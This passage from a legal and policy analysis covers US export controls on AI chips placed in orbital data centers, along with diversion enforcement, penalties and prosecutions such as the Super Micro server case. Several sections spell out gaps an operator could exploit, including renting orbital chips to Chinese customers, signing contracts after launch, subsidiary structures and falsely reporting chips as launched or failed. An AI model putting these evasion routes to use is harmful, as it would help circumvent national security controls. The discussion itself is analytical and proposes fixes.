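BIS added .z paragraphs for encrypting servers but none for spacecraft. An exporter can therefore argue that a satellite full of B200s is a 9A515 satellite. BIS could reply that an orbital data center is a solar-powered computer and belongs in 4A090. Given the stakes, the exporter should ask BIS for an official classification.

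In most cases, the satellite entry is stricter than the chip entry. Loose B200s can go to a Japanese company without a license, while a 9A515 satellite needs one for Japan unless an exception applies. The chip entry may be stricter for the United Arab Emirates. Loose B200s need a license to go there, but a July 2026 rule may have opened License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) to certain commercial satellites for the Emirates, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE*. STA lets exporters ship many sensitive items to trusted countries if the recipient signs a statement. An exporter that used it to deliver AI chips inside a satellite would be relying heavily on the 9A515 classification.

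A chipmaker could also move a chip out of 3A090 by hardening it against radiation, since 9A515 has paragraphs for radiation-hardened circuits. The lowest dose threshold in those paragraphs is 100,000 rads. Google tested a Trillium chip to 15,000 rads, more than enough for five years in low orbit, so the AI chips now going into space are mostly chips without radiation hardening, which stay in their usual entries.

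### A US satellite launched from Florida

Suppose TSMC ships 50 B200s from Taiwan to the United States, where a company in Seattle builds them into a satellite, trucks it to Cape Canaveral, launches it on an American rocket and controls it from Seattle. None of these steps is an export. Shipping the chips to the United States requires no US license, the truck journey stays within the country, and the launch is exempt.

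The company can still export something without realizing it. If it hires a French engineer who is not a permanent US resident and shows her how the satellite works, it has released technology to a foreign person, which counts as an export to France under the EAR. Emailing the drawings to a partner in Toulouse is also an export. Encryption protects the drawings in transit and in storage, but not once the partner opens them. If the company wants a ground station in northern Norway, where satellites in polar orbits pass often, any equipment specially designed to control the satellite needs its own classification before it is shipped.

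These mistakes show up in email, shared folders and visitor logs, and in contracts that promise a foreign partner "full technical support" without mentioning a license. They rarely show up in shipping records.

Suppose the Seattle company belongs to a parent in Shenzhen. The company can still buy B200s inside the United States, because the headquarters test does not apply to domestic sales, and launch them from Florida under the same exemption. It must keep real control of the satellite, since handing control to people in China would be an export. The FAA can refuse a payload that would endanger US national security or foreign policy, and the FCC can refuse the radio license. Either agency would probably stop such an obvious case, but neither has a rule about TPP.

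### A Japanese satellite launched from New Zealand

Sending a satellite to a foreign launch site is an ordinary export or reexport. The table shows how the rules apply to an American exporter when the recipient has no Chinese parent and will not rent significant computing power to Chinese companies.

| Launch site | Loose H100s | Commercial satellite containing H100s |
|---|---|---|
| SaxaVord, Britain | No license | No license |
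| Mahia, New Zealand | No license | License or license exception |
| Alcântara, Brazil | License, unless the recipient has a US headquarters or parent | License |
| Baikonur, Kazakhstan | License | License |

Britain is the easiest place to launch from because BIS removed most license requirements for satellites sent to Britain and Australia in 2024. Brazil became harder in November 2026, when BIS added it to the list of five countries. Russia runs the Baikonur site under a lease, so an application to launch there would almost certainly fail.

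Suppose a Japanese company builds a small satellite around two H100s and launches it from Mahia with Rocket Lab, an American company. The following steps matter:

1. An American seller ships the H100s to Japan. This is an export, but it needs no license.
2. The seller's engineers explain how to fit the chips into a satellite. This is an export of technology, and it can need a license even though the chips did not. Advice on cooling a server is usually harmless, while design know-how for a 9A515 satellite needs a license or an exception for Japan.
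3. The Japanese company ships the satellite to New Zealand. This is a reexport if the satellite is subject to the EAR as a whole. With $60,000 of chips in a $10 million satellite, the *de minimis* rule would normally keep it outside. Japan's own export law still applies.
4. Rocket Lab brings its rocket to New Zealand and fits the satellite to it. Rockets are on the Munitions List, so the State Department has to authorize the export. It also treats help with fitting any satellite to a launch vehicle as a defense service, whoever owns or built the satellite.
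5. Rocket Lab launches the satellite. This is neither an export nor a reexport.

The third step changes if the operator intends the satellite to join an orbital data center that will supply Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP. Section 744.24 has no *de minimis* level, as Morrison Foerster points out, so the Japanese company needs a US license to ship even this small satellite to New Zealand. The flight to Mahia is also the last movement for which BIS can require a license, because the launch itself doesn't count. If the operator signs its Chinese customers a month after launch, the shipment broke no rule unless the operator already knew they were coming.

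Shipping chips through a foreign launch site also gives a dishonest buyer a way to explain missing chips. BIS can send an inspector to count the servers in a Malaysian data center, but it can't count the chips in a satellite 600 kilometers up. A company could import 100 B200s, launch six, sell the other 94 and report that all 100 are in space.

The satellite's size would expose an exporter who claimed to have launched more chips than it could power. Each B200 uses about a kilowatt, and good solar panels produce roughly 300 watts per square meter, so 100 chips need more than 330 square meters of panel. A satellite with 20 square meters can run about six. Anyone can compare the exporter's paperwork with the satellite's published mass and power, and ground-based telescopes and radar can check its rough dimensions. BIS could make this easier by requiring, as a license condition, serial numbers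 and photographs from just before the launch company closes the rocket.

### A US satellite sold in orbit

An American satellite remains subject to the EAR after launch, but selling it in orbit does not move it to another country or take place inside one. BIS therefore wrote a special rule for such sales. Under section 734.13(a)(3), reprinted in Syfert's *15 C.F.R. § 734.13 Export*, it is an export when a person in the United States transfers a spacecraft's registration, control or ownership to certain foreigners.

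Registration means entry in a country's national register of space objects. Under the Outer Space Treaty, the country that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction and control over it. Transferring a satellite's registration, control or ownership is enough to count as an export, so an American company that keeps ownership but lets a company in Shenzhen steer the satellite has exported it.

The rule depends on the type of satellite. If a satellite can service, assemble or supply other spacecraft, transferring it to a person in any other country is an export. Transferring an ordinary commercial satellite, including a typical orbital data center, is an export only if the recipient is in a D:5 country or is a national of one. Under the stricter ITAR, transferring a satellite on the Munitions List to any foreign buyer is an export.

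Suppose the Seattle company sells its satellite with 50 B200s a year after launch:

| Buyer | Is the transfer of the satellite an export? |
|---|---|
| Company in Munich | No |
| Company in Shenzhen | Yes |
| Singapore subsidiary of the Shenzhen company | Probably not, if the subsidiary really controls the satellite |
| Company in Macau | Apparently not |

The first result is unsurprising because the Munich company could have bought the same chips on the ground without a license. BIS would refuse the Shenzhen sale, which the 2013 ban also covers. The last two rows are gaps because section 734.13(a)(3), unlike the chip rules, doesn't treat Macau like a D:5 country or apply the headquarters test to foreign subsidiaries. BIS last rewrote the section in 2016, six years before it controlled AI chips and seven before it introduced the headquarters test.

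BIS has other ways to stop the Singapore sale. The new owner needs software to command the satellite, manuals to operate it and perhaps equipment for a ground station. Sending any of these to Singapore is itself an export, and most items specific to the satellite need a license or a license exception. If the seller planned the transaction before launch to get around the headquarters test, BIS could also charge it with evasion, which is a violation even when each step looks lawful by itself. An early deposit from the buyer, or a satellite designed to the buyer's specifications, would be evidence of such planning. Separately, the seller must get the FCC's consent before it transfers the radio license.

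A parallel provision, section 734.14(a)(3), applies to the German buyer. Under it, a person outside the United States who transfers an American satellite to a D:5 national makes a reexport. If the Munich company resold the satellite to a buyer in Shenzhen, it would need a US license even though the satellite had never been in Germany.

The Singapore subsidiary could avoid most of these obstacles by buying the satellite and paying the American seller to keep running it, so that the software, manuals and radio license would stay in the United States. BIS could close this gap fairly easily by adding the headquarters test and Macau to section 734.13(a)(3). The 1984 law would not prevent that, because it exempts launches and reentries but not sales.

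## Selling computing power from orbit

Suppose the Seattle company launches ten satellites from Florida, each carrying 50 B200s, and rents all 500 chips to an internet company in Hangzhou. The chips' combined TPP is 18 million, 50% above the threshold in section 744.24. A data center operator in Malaysia would need a license to take on that customer, but the Seattle company apparently would not.

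### How the text applies to an American satellite

Section 744.24 applies only to an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer, and this arrangement appears to involve none of them. TSMC's shipment of the chips to the United States is an import, and the launch is exempt. Orbit is not part of any country, so no in-country transfer occurs there. BIS has taken the view since 2009 that renting out computing power is not an export either. The Hangzhou company is therefore in the same position as if it had rented 500 B200s in Virginia.

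That is an interpretation of the text, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not seem to have confirmed or rejected it. The BIS press release describes the problem as data centers "in third countries", which suggests that the bureau had buildings in mind. BIS could quote "wherever located" from the introduction against the Seattle company, but the chips' location matters only once somebody exports them.

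The government's practice supports the same reading. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* on December 9 that the Commerce Department had quietly let Chinese companies use Nvidia hardware in the United States, under both President Biden and the current Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick.

The headquarters test doesn't help BIS much, because it also depends on an export and the Hangzhou company never receives the chips. The test does cover "all destinations outside the United States", according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026), and orbit is outside the United States.

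BIS would have a better case if the customer got more than computing time. Under the special rule for sales in orbit, giving a company in China control of an American satellite is an export. Running a program on a satellite's chips is not the same as steering the satellite. But if the Hangzhou company rented a whole satellite, decided when its computers ran and could replace their low-level software, BIS could argue that the company had gained control of the satellite.

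A customer that wants its programs to run faster may ask how the satellite manages heat and power, and a detailed answer can also be an export of satellite technology to China. An operator that offers an ordinary cloud login and a public manual avoids both problems.

### Laws that do not depend on an export

Some American rules apply to what people do, even if no item moves. Section 744.6 of the EAR limits the support that "US persons", including American companies, can give to foreign weapons of mass destruction and missiles, and to the military-intelligence services of China and several other countries. If the Seattle company knew that its customer was training a model for Chinese military intelligence, it would need a license wherever the chips were.

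BIS could not easily extend that rule to every Chinese customer. Latham & Watkins note that ECRA lets the government control only certain activities of US persons. The statute's list covers particular weapons and facilities, and foreign military, security and intelligence services. An online retailer in Hangzhou is not on that list, though BIS might argue that it works for one of the listed services.

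Sanctions are broader in one way, because the Treasury Department generally prohibits American companies from providing any service to the people and companies on its main blocking list, or to customers in Iran or North Korea. Renting out a satellite's computing power is a service, so the ban applies wherever the chips are. However, few of China's large technology companies are on that list. Treasury has put some of the others on a separate list that restricts only trading in their securities.

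The Entity List leaves another gap because it restricts the supply of items, not of services as such. On this reading, the Seattle company could rent B200s in orbit to a listed Chinese company that could not legally buy even the less powerful H20. The Seattle company would be unwise to try this without asking BIS first.

The president could prohibit such rentals under the emergency economic powers used for most sanctions. In January 2024, the Commerce Department relied on those powers when it proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers.

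The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate remote use of orbiting chips more directly. Its definition of remote access covers items subject to US jurisdiction, and American-made items remain so wherever they are. An engineer in Hangzhou who logs in to an American satellite is using such an item from another location, which meets the definition even if nothing is exported. The 1984 law on launches would not prevent this, since it concerns only exports and imports.

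### An ally's satellite

Now suppose a Japanese company buys the same 500 B200s from an American seller, builds them into ten satellites and launches them from Japan. The launch is exempt, but the shipment to Japan is an export. If the seller knows that the satellites will supply the Hangzhou company, and the supply counts as coming from one data center or linked ones, the seller needs a license. The table assumes that the supply counts this way for all the satellites.

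| Where the chips are | Seller knows of the Chinese contract before shipping | Operator signs the contract after launch or installation |
|---|---|---|
| Data center in Virginia | No license | No license |
| American satellites launched from Florida | No license | No license |
| American satellites launched from New Zealand | License | Probably no license |
| Japanese satellites launched from Japan | License | Probably no license |
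| Data center in Osaka | License | License |

The right-hand column differs between Osaka and orbit because of the term "in-country". When an operator takes on a large Chinese customer, the use of its chips changes within Japan if they are in Osaka, but 600 kilometers up if they are on a satellite. BIS could argue that a satellite registered in Japan and run from Tokyo counts as Japanese for this purpose, but the EAR do not provide for that.

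An operator could exploit this by delaying the signature until after launch. But a company rarely builds ten satellites without some idea of who will pay for them, so a contract signed a week after launch would attract suspicion.

Japanese competitors could reasonably complain about the middle column, because they would need a license to serve a customer that an American operator launching from Florida could serve without one. Yet BIS wrote the rule to keep American computing power from that same customer.

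### How many satellites make a data center

The table shows how many satellites would exceed the threshold of 12 million TPP if Chinese customers rented all their chips.

| Satellite | AI chips on board | TPP per satellite | Satellites needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starcloud's first satellite | 1 H100 | 15,824 | 759 |
| The Seattle company's satellite | 50 B200s | 1.8 million | 7 |
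| SpaceX's 100-kilowatt design | 50 to 70 GB300s | 3.0 to 4.2 million | 3 to 5 |
| Starcloud's planned 40-megawatt module | about 20,000 GB300s | about 1.2 billion | 1 |

The chip counts in the last two rows are estimates based on the power supply. The module is far beyond anything in orbit today. Starcloud plans to attach many such modules to a central spine with one large solar array, according to *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a detailed cost study by the research group Forethought. Such a structure is plainly one data center. Renting out 1 percent of a single module would bring the operator to the threshold.

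A constellation of separate satellites is harder to classify. In the subtitle of *Orbital data centers?*, DCD asks whether such projects are data centers or "just distributed LEO compute" (computing spread over low Earth orbit). The answer matters legally because, if each satellite is its own data center and none are linked, an operator with SpaceX's design could rent a million satellites to Chinese companies without exceeding the threshold at any of them.

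That result is unlikely to hold under BIS's rule on linked data centers, since a laser beam carrying data should count as a digital link. Whether the satellites count as one facility depends on how they use the link. If they only relay a customer's messages to the ground, they resemble separate data centers on the same internet connection, but if one satellite takes over another's computing, they are working as a single facility.

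Many constellations will have to pass work between satellites. A satellite in low orbit is in view of any one ground station for only a few minutes at a time, and in some orbits it also regularly loses sunlight. Policy Gradients' *A Wardenclyffe in Space*, an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, describes one of the orbits SpaceX requested, in which a satellite circles the Earth every 95 minutes and spends 30 of them in shadow. In shadow, the satellite could run on batteries, compute more slowly, or hand its work to satellites in sunlight. An operator whose satellites hand off work would have trouble claiming that they are separate.

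Slow links limit what a Chinese customer could do, though they do not change the classification. Today's commercial laser links carry between 1 and 100 gigabits a second over thousands of kilometers, according to Forethought. If several satellites together trained a model with a trillion weights and exchanged a two-byte update for each weight at every step, each exchange would total 16 trillion bits and take 160 seconds at 100 gigabits a second. Over 100,000 steps, the satellites would spend 185 days on communication alone. Google's Project Suncatcher aims for 1 to 2 terabits a second by flying satellites within about a kilometer of each other. At 2 terabits a second, the same exchanges would take about nine days.

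Running a finished model is much easier because one satellite can do it alone. Four GB300s, each with 288 gigabytes of memory, can hold the trillion weights at one byte per weight. A satellite with 50 GB300s could therefore run a dozen copies of the model. Two or three such satellites could support a substantial online service without exceeding the threshold, even if BIS counted them together.

An operator that wanted to rent out more computing power could divide its satellites into small groups that share no work. If an operator on the ground claimed that two sites were separate in this way, a network company carrying data between them might notice traffic that contradicted the claim. A narrow laser beam between satellites is much harder for an outsider to observe, so BIS would depend heavily on the operator's own logs.

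### State of registry and the "digital flag state"

A satellite in orbit remains subject to the law of its state of registry under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty. Mondaq's *Off World Compute Earthly Laws* explains that Article VI also makes states responsible for private activities in space, which they must authorize and supervise. The United States can therefore regulate an American satellite while it passes over China, and the overflight gives China no jurisdiction.

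Jurisdiction over a satellite lets a country apply its laws there, but doesn't mean that every law applies. The D.C. Bar's *Will In-Space Data Centers Take Privacy Laws Beyond Earth?* argues that European privacy law may apply to a satellite registered in an EU country, as it does to a ship or an embassy. The US patent statute generally treats an invention used on an American space object as used in the United States. The EAR have no equivalent provision, and they define the United States as a list of places on Earth.

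Joseph Yaffe proposes a "digital flag state" rule in Bloomberg Law's *'Digital Flag State' Rule Would Give Space Law a Regulatory Boost* (2026). The rule is modeled on ships, which follow the law of their flag on the high seas. Regulators would treat an American-licensed satellite as US soil for export control and data privacy, whatever country it was flying over. Other countries' data laws would apply only where data was sent from or received on the ground. In return, the operator would have to prove that the hardware was physically isolated and that nobody had tampered with it. The proof would come from cryptographic attestation, in which a chip uses a secret key to sign a report about its own state that others can check remotely.

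Yaffe is the chief operating officer and chief legal officer of Aetherflux, which is planning orbital data centers. His proposal would help the company sell to banks and defense contractors, which worry that sending controlled data to a satellite might count as exporting it. Although Aetherflux stands to gain, the problem he identifies is real. BIS already exempts data that stays encrypted from sender to recipient, but a satellite normally has to decrypt data to process it.

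Yaffe's proposal to treat American satellites as US soil would let a Chinese company rent chips on them as it rents chips in Virginia, confirming what now appears to be a gap in the controls. If BIS applied the same principle to other countries, a Japanese satellite would count as part of Japan, and taking on a large Chinese customer after launch would be an in-country transfer that needs a license. The proposal does require hardware controls that prevent "electronic access" by foreign actors. Taken literally, that would exclude every foreign customer, but Yaffe probably means intruders. A regulator that adopted the idea should explicitly exclude remote use by D:5 companies.

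Registration also raises the problem of flags of convenience. Shipowners have long registered vessels in Panama or Liberia for lower costs and lighter rules, and a post on Project DISCO, a tech trade association's blog, calls for the United States to prevent the same thing in space. A satellite operator has less choice than a shipowner, because only a state that launches a satellite, arranges its launch or provides the territory or site can register it. But a company could set up a subsidiary in a permissive country and buy the launch through it. Patent lawyers already plan for this. MBHB's *These Are Not the Droids You’re Looking For (They’re Registered in Panama)* suggests relying on court decisions that look at where people control a system and benefit from it. Under that approach, a Panamanian satellite run from Seattle for customers in Hangzhou would meet the condition on control for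 counting as American, but not the one on benefit.

Registering a satellite abroad offers less protection from chip export controls than from patent claims. American chips remain subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) wherever the satellite is registered, and the company's staff and bank accounts are still on the ground, where governments can reach them.

### Oversight, customer checks and theft

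Critics fear that orbital computing will escape regulators. JURIST's *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026), a commentary by Vishal Sharma, calls data-center satellites "Legal Ghost Ships" that no audit or subpoena can reach. Sharma notes that regulators can't board a satellite, and wants international law to require hardware that continuously proves its own compliance.

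He is right that officials can't board the satellite, but wrong to think that puts the company beyond the reach of a subpoena. Without touching the satellite, an American court can order the Seattle company to hand over its customer records or cut off an account, and can jail or fine people who refuse. The company also needs a radio license, ground stations and permission for its next launch. A foreign operator with no American business would be much harder to compel, but so would the owner of a data center in a country that refuses to cooperate.

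The loss of physical inspection is more serious. On the ground, an inspector can read a chip's serial number and trace its cables. In orbit, attestation has to replace both, and it is only as reliable as the chip's software and secret keys. Policy Gradients cites Nvidia's RTX 3060 gaming card. In 2021, Nvidia wrote software that halved the card's speed when it detected cryptocurrency mining, but users escaped the limit with a leaked test version. Policy Gradients still predicts that orbital computing will improve software controls, because operators will have few other ways to change a chip's behavior after launch. If these controls improve, BIS could use the same methods on the ground.

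Customer checks are nearly the same in orbit as on the ground. A user in Hangzhou can connect over the ordinary internet to a ground station in Washington State, which forwards his program to the satellite. The operator sees an account, a payment and an internet address, as any cloud company does, and a front company in Singapore can deceive it in the same way. But the due diligence that BIS requires of foreign data center operators apparently doesn't bind the Seattle company, because nobody exported its chips.

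Orbit is much better at preventing theft, because nobody can remove a B200 from a satellite and sell it in Shenzhen. On the ground, chips leave the building for legitimate repairs, which gives a dishonest operator an excuse for missing ones. Forethought assumes that about 9 percent of chips in orbit will fail each year, or 38 percent over five years, and that the failed chips will stay in place. An operator might falsely report working chips as failed to understate its TPP, but it could not resell them.

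Model weights are also harder to steal from a satellite, because no staff work there or visit for maintenance, but the ground stations remain vulnerable. In 2022, hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems across Europe through the ground network of the American company Viasat. Satellites are easier to destroy than buildings, though this matters more to the customer than to BIS.

### How soon it could matter

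The economics of selling computing power from orbit depend mostly on the cost of launch. Forethought compared the five-year cost of a gigawatt of computing on the ground and in orbit. Each total includes $25.6 billion for the computing hardware.

| Data center | Cost over five years (billions of dollars) |
|---|---|
| Ground, with solar panels and batteries | 42.5 |
| Ground, connected to the grid | 37.6 |
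| Ground, with solar panels and gas | 36.8 |
| Orbit, at $250 per kilogram | 48.2 |
| Orbit, at $100 per kilogram | 35.0 |
| Orbit, at $50 per kilogram | 30.3 |

In May 2026, launching a kilogram into orbit cost about $1,500, 15 times the price at which the two become roughly equal. The group expects any large drop in launch costs to come from SpaceX's Starship. A Starship costs an estimated $90 million to build and $5 million to fly. If both stages flew ten times, each flight would carry 150 tonnes for about $14 million, or $93 per kilogram. By early 2026, SpaceX had reused a booster but had not recovered an upper stage intact.

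Forethought concluded that orbit was unlikely to hold a meaningful share of the world's computing before 2030. In its slow scenario, SpaceX launches about four gigawatts of computing capacity during 2031. In its fast scenario, up to 100 gigawatts are running in orbit by the end of 2030, which would take more than 10,000 launches in a year. The FAA's site approvals allowed 145 Starship launches a year, enough for about half a gigawatt.

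Elon Musk said in early 2026 that space would be the cheapest place for AI within three years. Policy Gradients estimated that orbital data centers would cost roughly three times as much as ground ones unless launch prices fall tenfold. Forethought's figures support that ratio. If 145 launches of 150 tonnes each carry half a gigawatt, each kilowatt weighs about 43.5 kilograms. At $1,500 per kilogram, launching a gigawatt costs about $65 billion, which brings the combined cost of launch and computing hardware to about 2.4 times that of the grid-connected data center. Adding the solar panels, radiators and spare capacity would bring the ratio close to three.

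Others doubt that large orbital data centers can work at all. Tokos (2026), in *Orbital data centers’ feasibility gap is a governance risk*, cites a calculation that cooling a single one would take 2.15 million square feet (about 200,000 square meters) of radiators. Forethought calculates that a panel at 20 degrees Celsius can shed 633 watts per square meter. At that rate, the radiators could cool about 126 megawatts, enough for a big data center, so their size does not by itself show that the project is impossible. But nobody has flown radiators of the kind Forethought assumes at anything near that scale.

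SpaceX has since raised about $75 billion, by selling more than 555 million shares at $135 each in June, and received FCC approval for Starmind in November. Neither the money nor the approval makes Starship reusable, and the FCC's first deadline, in 2033, doesn't force the company to hurry. SpaceX might still build early and at a loss to secure the market while it has the only cheap heavy rocket.

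A small share of the world's computing could still exceed the threshold in section 744.24. The 200 or so GB300s needed would weigh around 17 tonnes with their panels and radiators, about what one of SpaceX's existing Falcon 9 rockets can carry. Launching them would cost $26 million at the May price. So a Chinese company could cross the threshold in orbit long before orbital computing becomes cheap.

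A Chinese company would have little reason to rent computing power in orbit. Tencent rented 15,000 B200s through a Japanese company for $1.2 billion. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, satellites carrying that many would weigh about 980 tonnes and cost nearly $1.5 billion to launch, not counting the chips. American data centers offer the same apparent freedom from section 744.24 at roughly a third of the total cost. An American satellite operator might also refuse the business. SpaceX, for example, has classified government contracts and would risk a great deal by renting to a Chinese customer.

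A rule covering rentals from "data centers in the United States" would close the gap on the ground but leave satellites out, giving the customers it cut off more reason to rent computing power in orbit. The Remote Access Security Act avoids this problem because its definition does not depend on where the chip is. If Congress or BIS writes a narrower rule, it could add the words "or on a space object under US jurisdiction", which would be easy now, while there are few satellites it would affect.

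## Finding and proving diversion

Export officials use the term "diversion" for moving a controlled item to a user, place or use that its authorization does not allow. Chips on the ground are much easier to resell illegally than chips in orbit, because a server worth several hundred thousand dollars fits on a pallet. Investigators usually learn of a diversion after the servers have gone, and must then use records to work out where the machines went and what the people who moved them knew.

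### What the government has to prove

Leads come from customs records, license applications, banks, informants and sellers' own audits. An investigator might notice that a company has imported 2,000 servers into a country where it has no data center, or that someone in Shenzhen has asked for repairs on a server sold to Thailand. In the Sophgo case, the lead came from a finished Huawei product.

To penalize an unlicensed shipment, BIS has to show that the item was subject to the EAR and that someone exported, reexported or transferred it without the required license. Serial numbers are especially good evidence because they connect a machine in China with a particular American sale. BIS generally doesn't have to show that the seller acted knowingly. A Malaysian distributor that ships H100s to Shenzhen by clerical error has still committed a violation, though BIS would probably treat it leniently.

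Under an end-use control such as section 744.24, the license requirement depends on knowledge, so BIS has to prove knowledge too. For a criminal conviction under ECRA, prosecutors have to prove willfulness, meaning that the defendant knew the conduct was illegal. Concealment, such as inventing a customer, often provides the proof, because a seller who had merely misread the rules would have no reason to do it.

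Renting chips in foreign data centers was generally lawful before November 2026, so evidence that Chinese engineers used them before then is usually not enough to prove diversion. The government has to show that the chips moved, or that the owner was really a Chinese company that needed a license to buy them.

### BIS's staff and inspections

The enforcement unit at BIS has 299 positions, 25 officials overseas and a budget of $122 million for fiscal year 2026, its head told Congress in July (Kessler 2026, in *FY27 BIS Budget*). It enforces the controls on all dual-use goods, from machine tools to chemicals. The administration has asked Congress for $301 million for fiscal year 2027, which would fund 669 positions and 65 officials overseas.

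Most of the new staff would be investigators. According to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*, the request includes 290 special agents and 57 analysts but does little for the licensing and guidance that companies need to follow the rules. The administration also wants ten years to bring a case instead of five. For a shipment in January 2027, that would move the deadline from 2032 to 2037, when the servers would be obsolete but the records might still exist.

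BIS's main tool abroad is the end-use check, in which an officer visits a foreign company to confirm that it exists and that the goods are there. BIS made more than 1,400 of these checks in 60 countries in fiscal year 2024, according to an amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026). It processed over 45,000 license applications in 2024, or roughly 32 for every check, though some checks concern goods that shipped without a license. According to the same amendment, BIS had only 11 export control officers abroad as of 2025. If they had made all 1,400 checks, each would have averaged about one every two working days.

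The officers were also spread unevenly. The Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge* reported that one officer covered Australia and all of Southeast Asia, which is involved in most of the cases below. Some of the 25 officials Kessler counts may since have joined that officer.

The Commerce Department's inspector general also found problems with the checks that more officers would not solve. In May, Commerce OIG (2026) reported that inspectors had not submitted evidence from their visits to supervisors for review, and that BIS did not always open an investigation after a check with an unfavorable result. In a June audit of checks on goods already shipped to China and Hong Kong, Commerce OIG (2026) found that managers had not made sure the checks took place for the open cases it reviewed. The June audit is more worrying because case-by-case approval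 of H200 sales to China assumes that BIS can verify what Chinese buyers do with the chips.

### Penalties

BIS can impose civil penalties and take away a company's right to export. Only the Justice Department can prosecute, usually with BIS and FBI agents gathering the evidence.

The maximum civil penalty is about $374,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. Twice the value is higher for anything worth more than $187,000, which includes most AI servers. BIS's enforcement chief, David Peters, told Congress in February that the maximum was too low to deter violators and compared it with the $1.2 million maximum for military exports, according to the Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement* (2026). That comparison matters mostly for cheap goods, because the maximum for a $10 million shipment of servers is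 already $20 million.

Even so, the fine alone may not deter a smuggler. Suppose he buys a server for $300,000 and sells it in China for $450,000. His profit is $150,000 and the maximum penalty is $600,000, so he can expect to make money if his chance of paying the penalty is below 25 percent. Prison is a bigger deterrent, because conspiring to violate ECRA carries up to 20 years.

BIS imposed $324 million in penalties in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024. Officials describe this as an 18-fold increase over the Biden administration, but the comparison depends heavily on which Biden year is used. In April 2023, BIS fined the disk drive maker Seagate $300 million for sales to Huawei, so penalties that year were roughly as large as in 2025.

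The largest recent settlements did not involve AI chips. Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million for sending chipmaking equipment to a Chinese company on the Entity List. Peters called that the statutory maximum, which implies sales of about $126 million. Cadence Design Systems paid BIS $95 million over chip design software, and Bosch's penalties over microelectronics and automotive software came to $36 million. In AI chip cases, the government has mostly prosecuted individuals and small companies. It had charged 17 people in six investigations by mid-November 2026.

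### The $2.5 billion server case

The largest of these prosecutions concerns servers from an American manufacturer widely believed to be Super Micro Computer, of California. In March 2026, prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of the company; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker.

Prosecutors allege that the three men got a company in Southeast Asia to order the servers as if for its own use, according to the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. The manufacturer assembled many of the servers in the United States and shipped them through Taiwan to the Southeast Asian company, which allegedly had them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China. Brokers with Chinese customers had already arranged the sales.

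The buyer purchased about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The indictment specifically alleges that at least $510 million worth were diverted between late April and mid-May 2025, though news reports often give the full $2.5 billion as the value of the diverted servers. At an assumed $350,000 per eight-chip server, $510 million comes to about 1,460 servers and 11,700 chips, and $2.5 billion comes to about 57,000 chips.

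In August 2025, the manufacturer's auditors visited the warehouse where the buyer was supposedly storing its purchases and, according to prosecutors, found thousands of non-working replicas. The defendants allegedly used some of them again for a Commerce Department inspection in December, and surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing them. Prosecutors have not disclosed what first made investigators suspicious.

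The warehouse should have been a warning sign even if every server in it had been real. AI servers lose value quickly, so a genuine operator wants them running within weeks. A $2.5 billion purchase would buy about 7,100 servers. At 12 kilowatts each, including cooling, they would need 86 megawatts. An operator planning to use them would have had a large data center to show the auditors, or at least a construction site and an electricity contract.

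Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, to four counts, including conspiracies to violate the export controls and to obstruct justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). His plea does not establish the guilt of the other two. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the court has moved his trial to March 2027 (Patel, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, 2026). Chang was still a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges.

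Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, and they describe its compliance staff as victims of the deception. The company has fired Sun and cut ties with the other two. Its legal position could still become difficult, because courts often attribute a senior executive's knowledge to his company. Patel reports that Super Micro has received a grand jury subpoena, though prosecutors send those to witnesses as well as suspects.

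### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out computing power from data centers in Southeast Asia. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had grown out of a Chinese gaming company and had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's products.

The US government has confirmed much less. In a joint statement on November 16, 2026, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) gave this sequence:

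- 2024: Commerce's monitoring turned up suspicious activity, and the department opened an investigation.
- May 2025: Investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- June 2025: Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang.
- Afterwards: The Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation.

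The departments did not disclose what the inspectors found, how many chips were involved or where they think the chips went. No charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia had been reported as of November 11, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). Megaspeed is therefore only suspected of diversion. If its chips are all still in its data centers and its owners are not Chinese, it may have broken no US export rule by renting to Chinese customers before November 19.

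On November 9, the New York Times reported that the Commerce Department's chip-smuggling inquiry had suddenly stopped when investigators were deep into it. Slashdot's headline for the story, *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026), attributes the halt to Nvidia. Two days later, YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026) reported that investigators had to clear any contact with Nvidia through Kessler after Nvidia's lawyer called him. Commerce has not said who gave that order. It says the inquiry was paused because the Justice Department asked for it.

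Both accounts could be true. Prosecutors often ask a civil agency to stop its interviews once a criminal case begins, because witnesses who give two versions of events are easier to discredit at trial. A company's lawyer may also call a senior official without getting the result he wants. The order of events would help settle the matter, because the Justice Department's request cannot explain Kessler's restriction on contact with Nvidia if the restriction came first.

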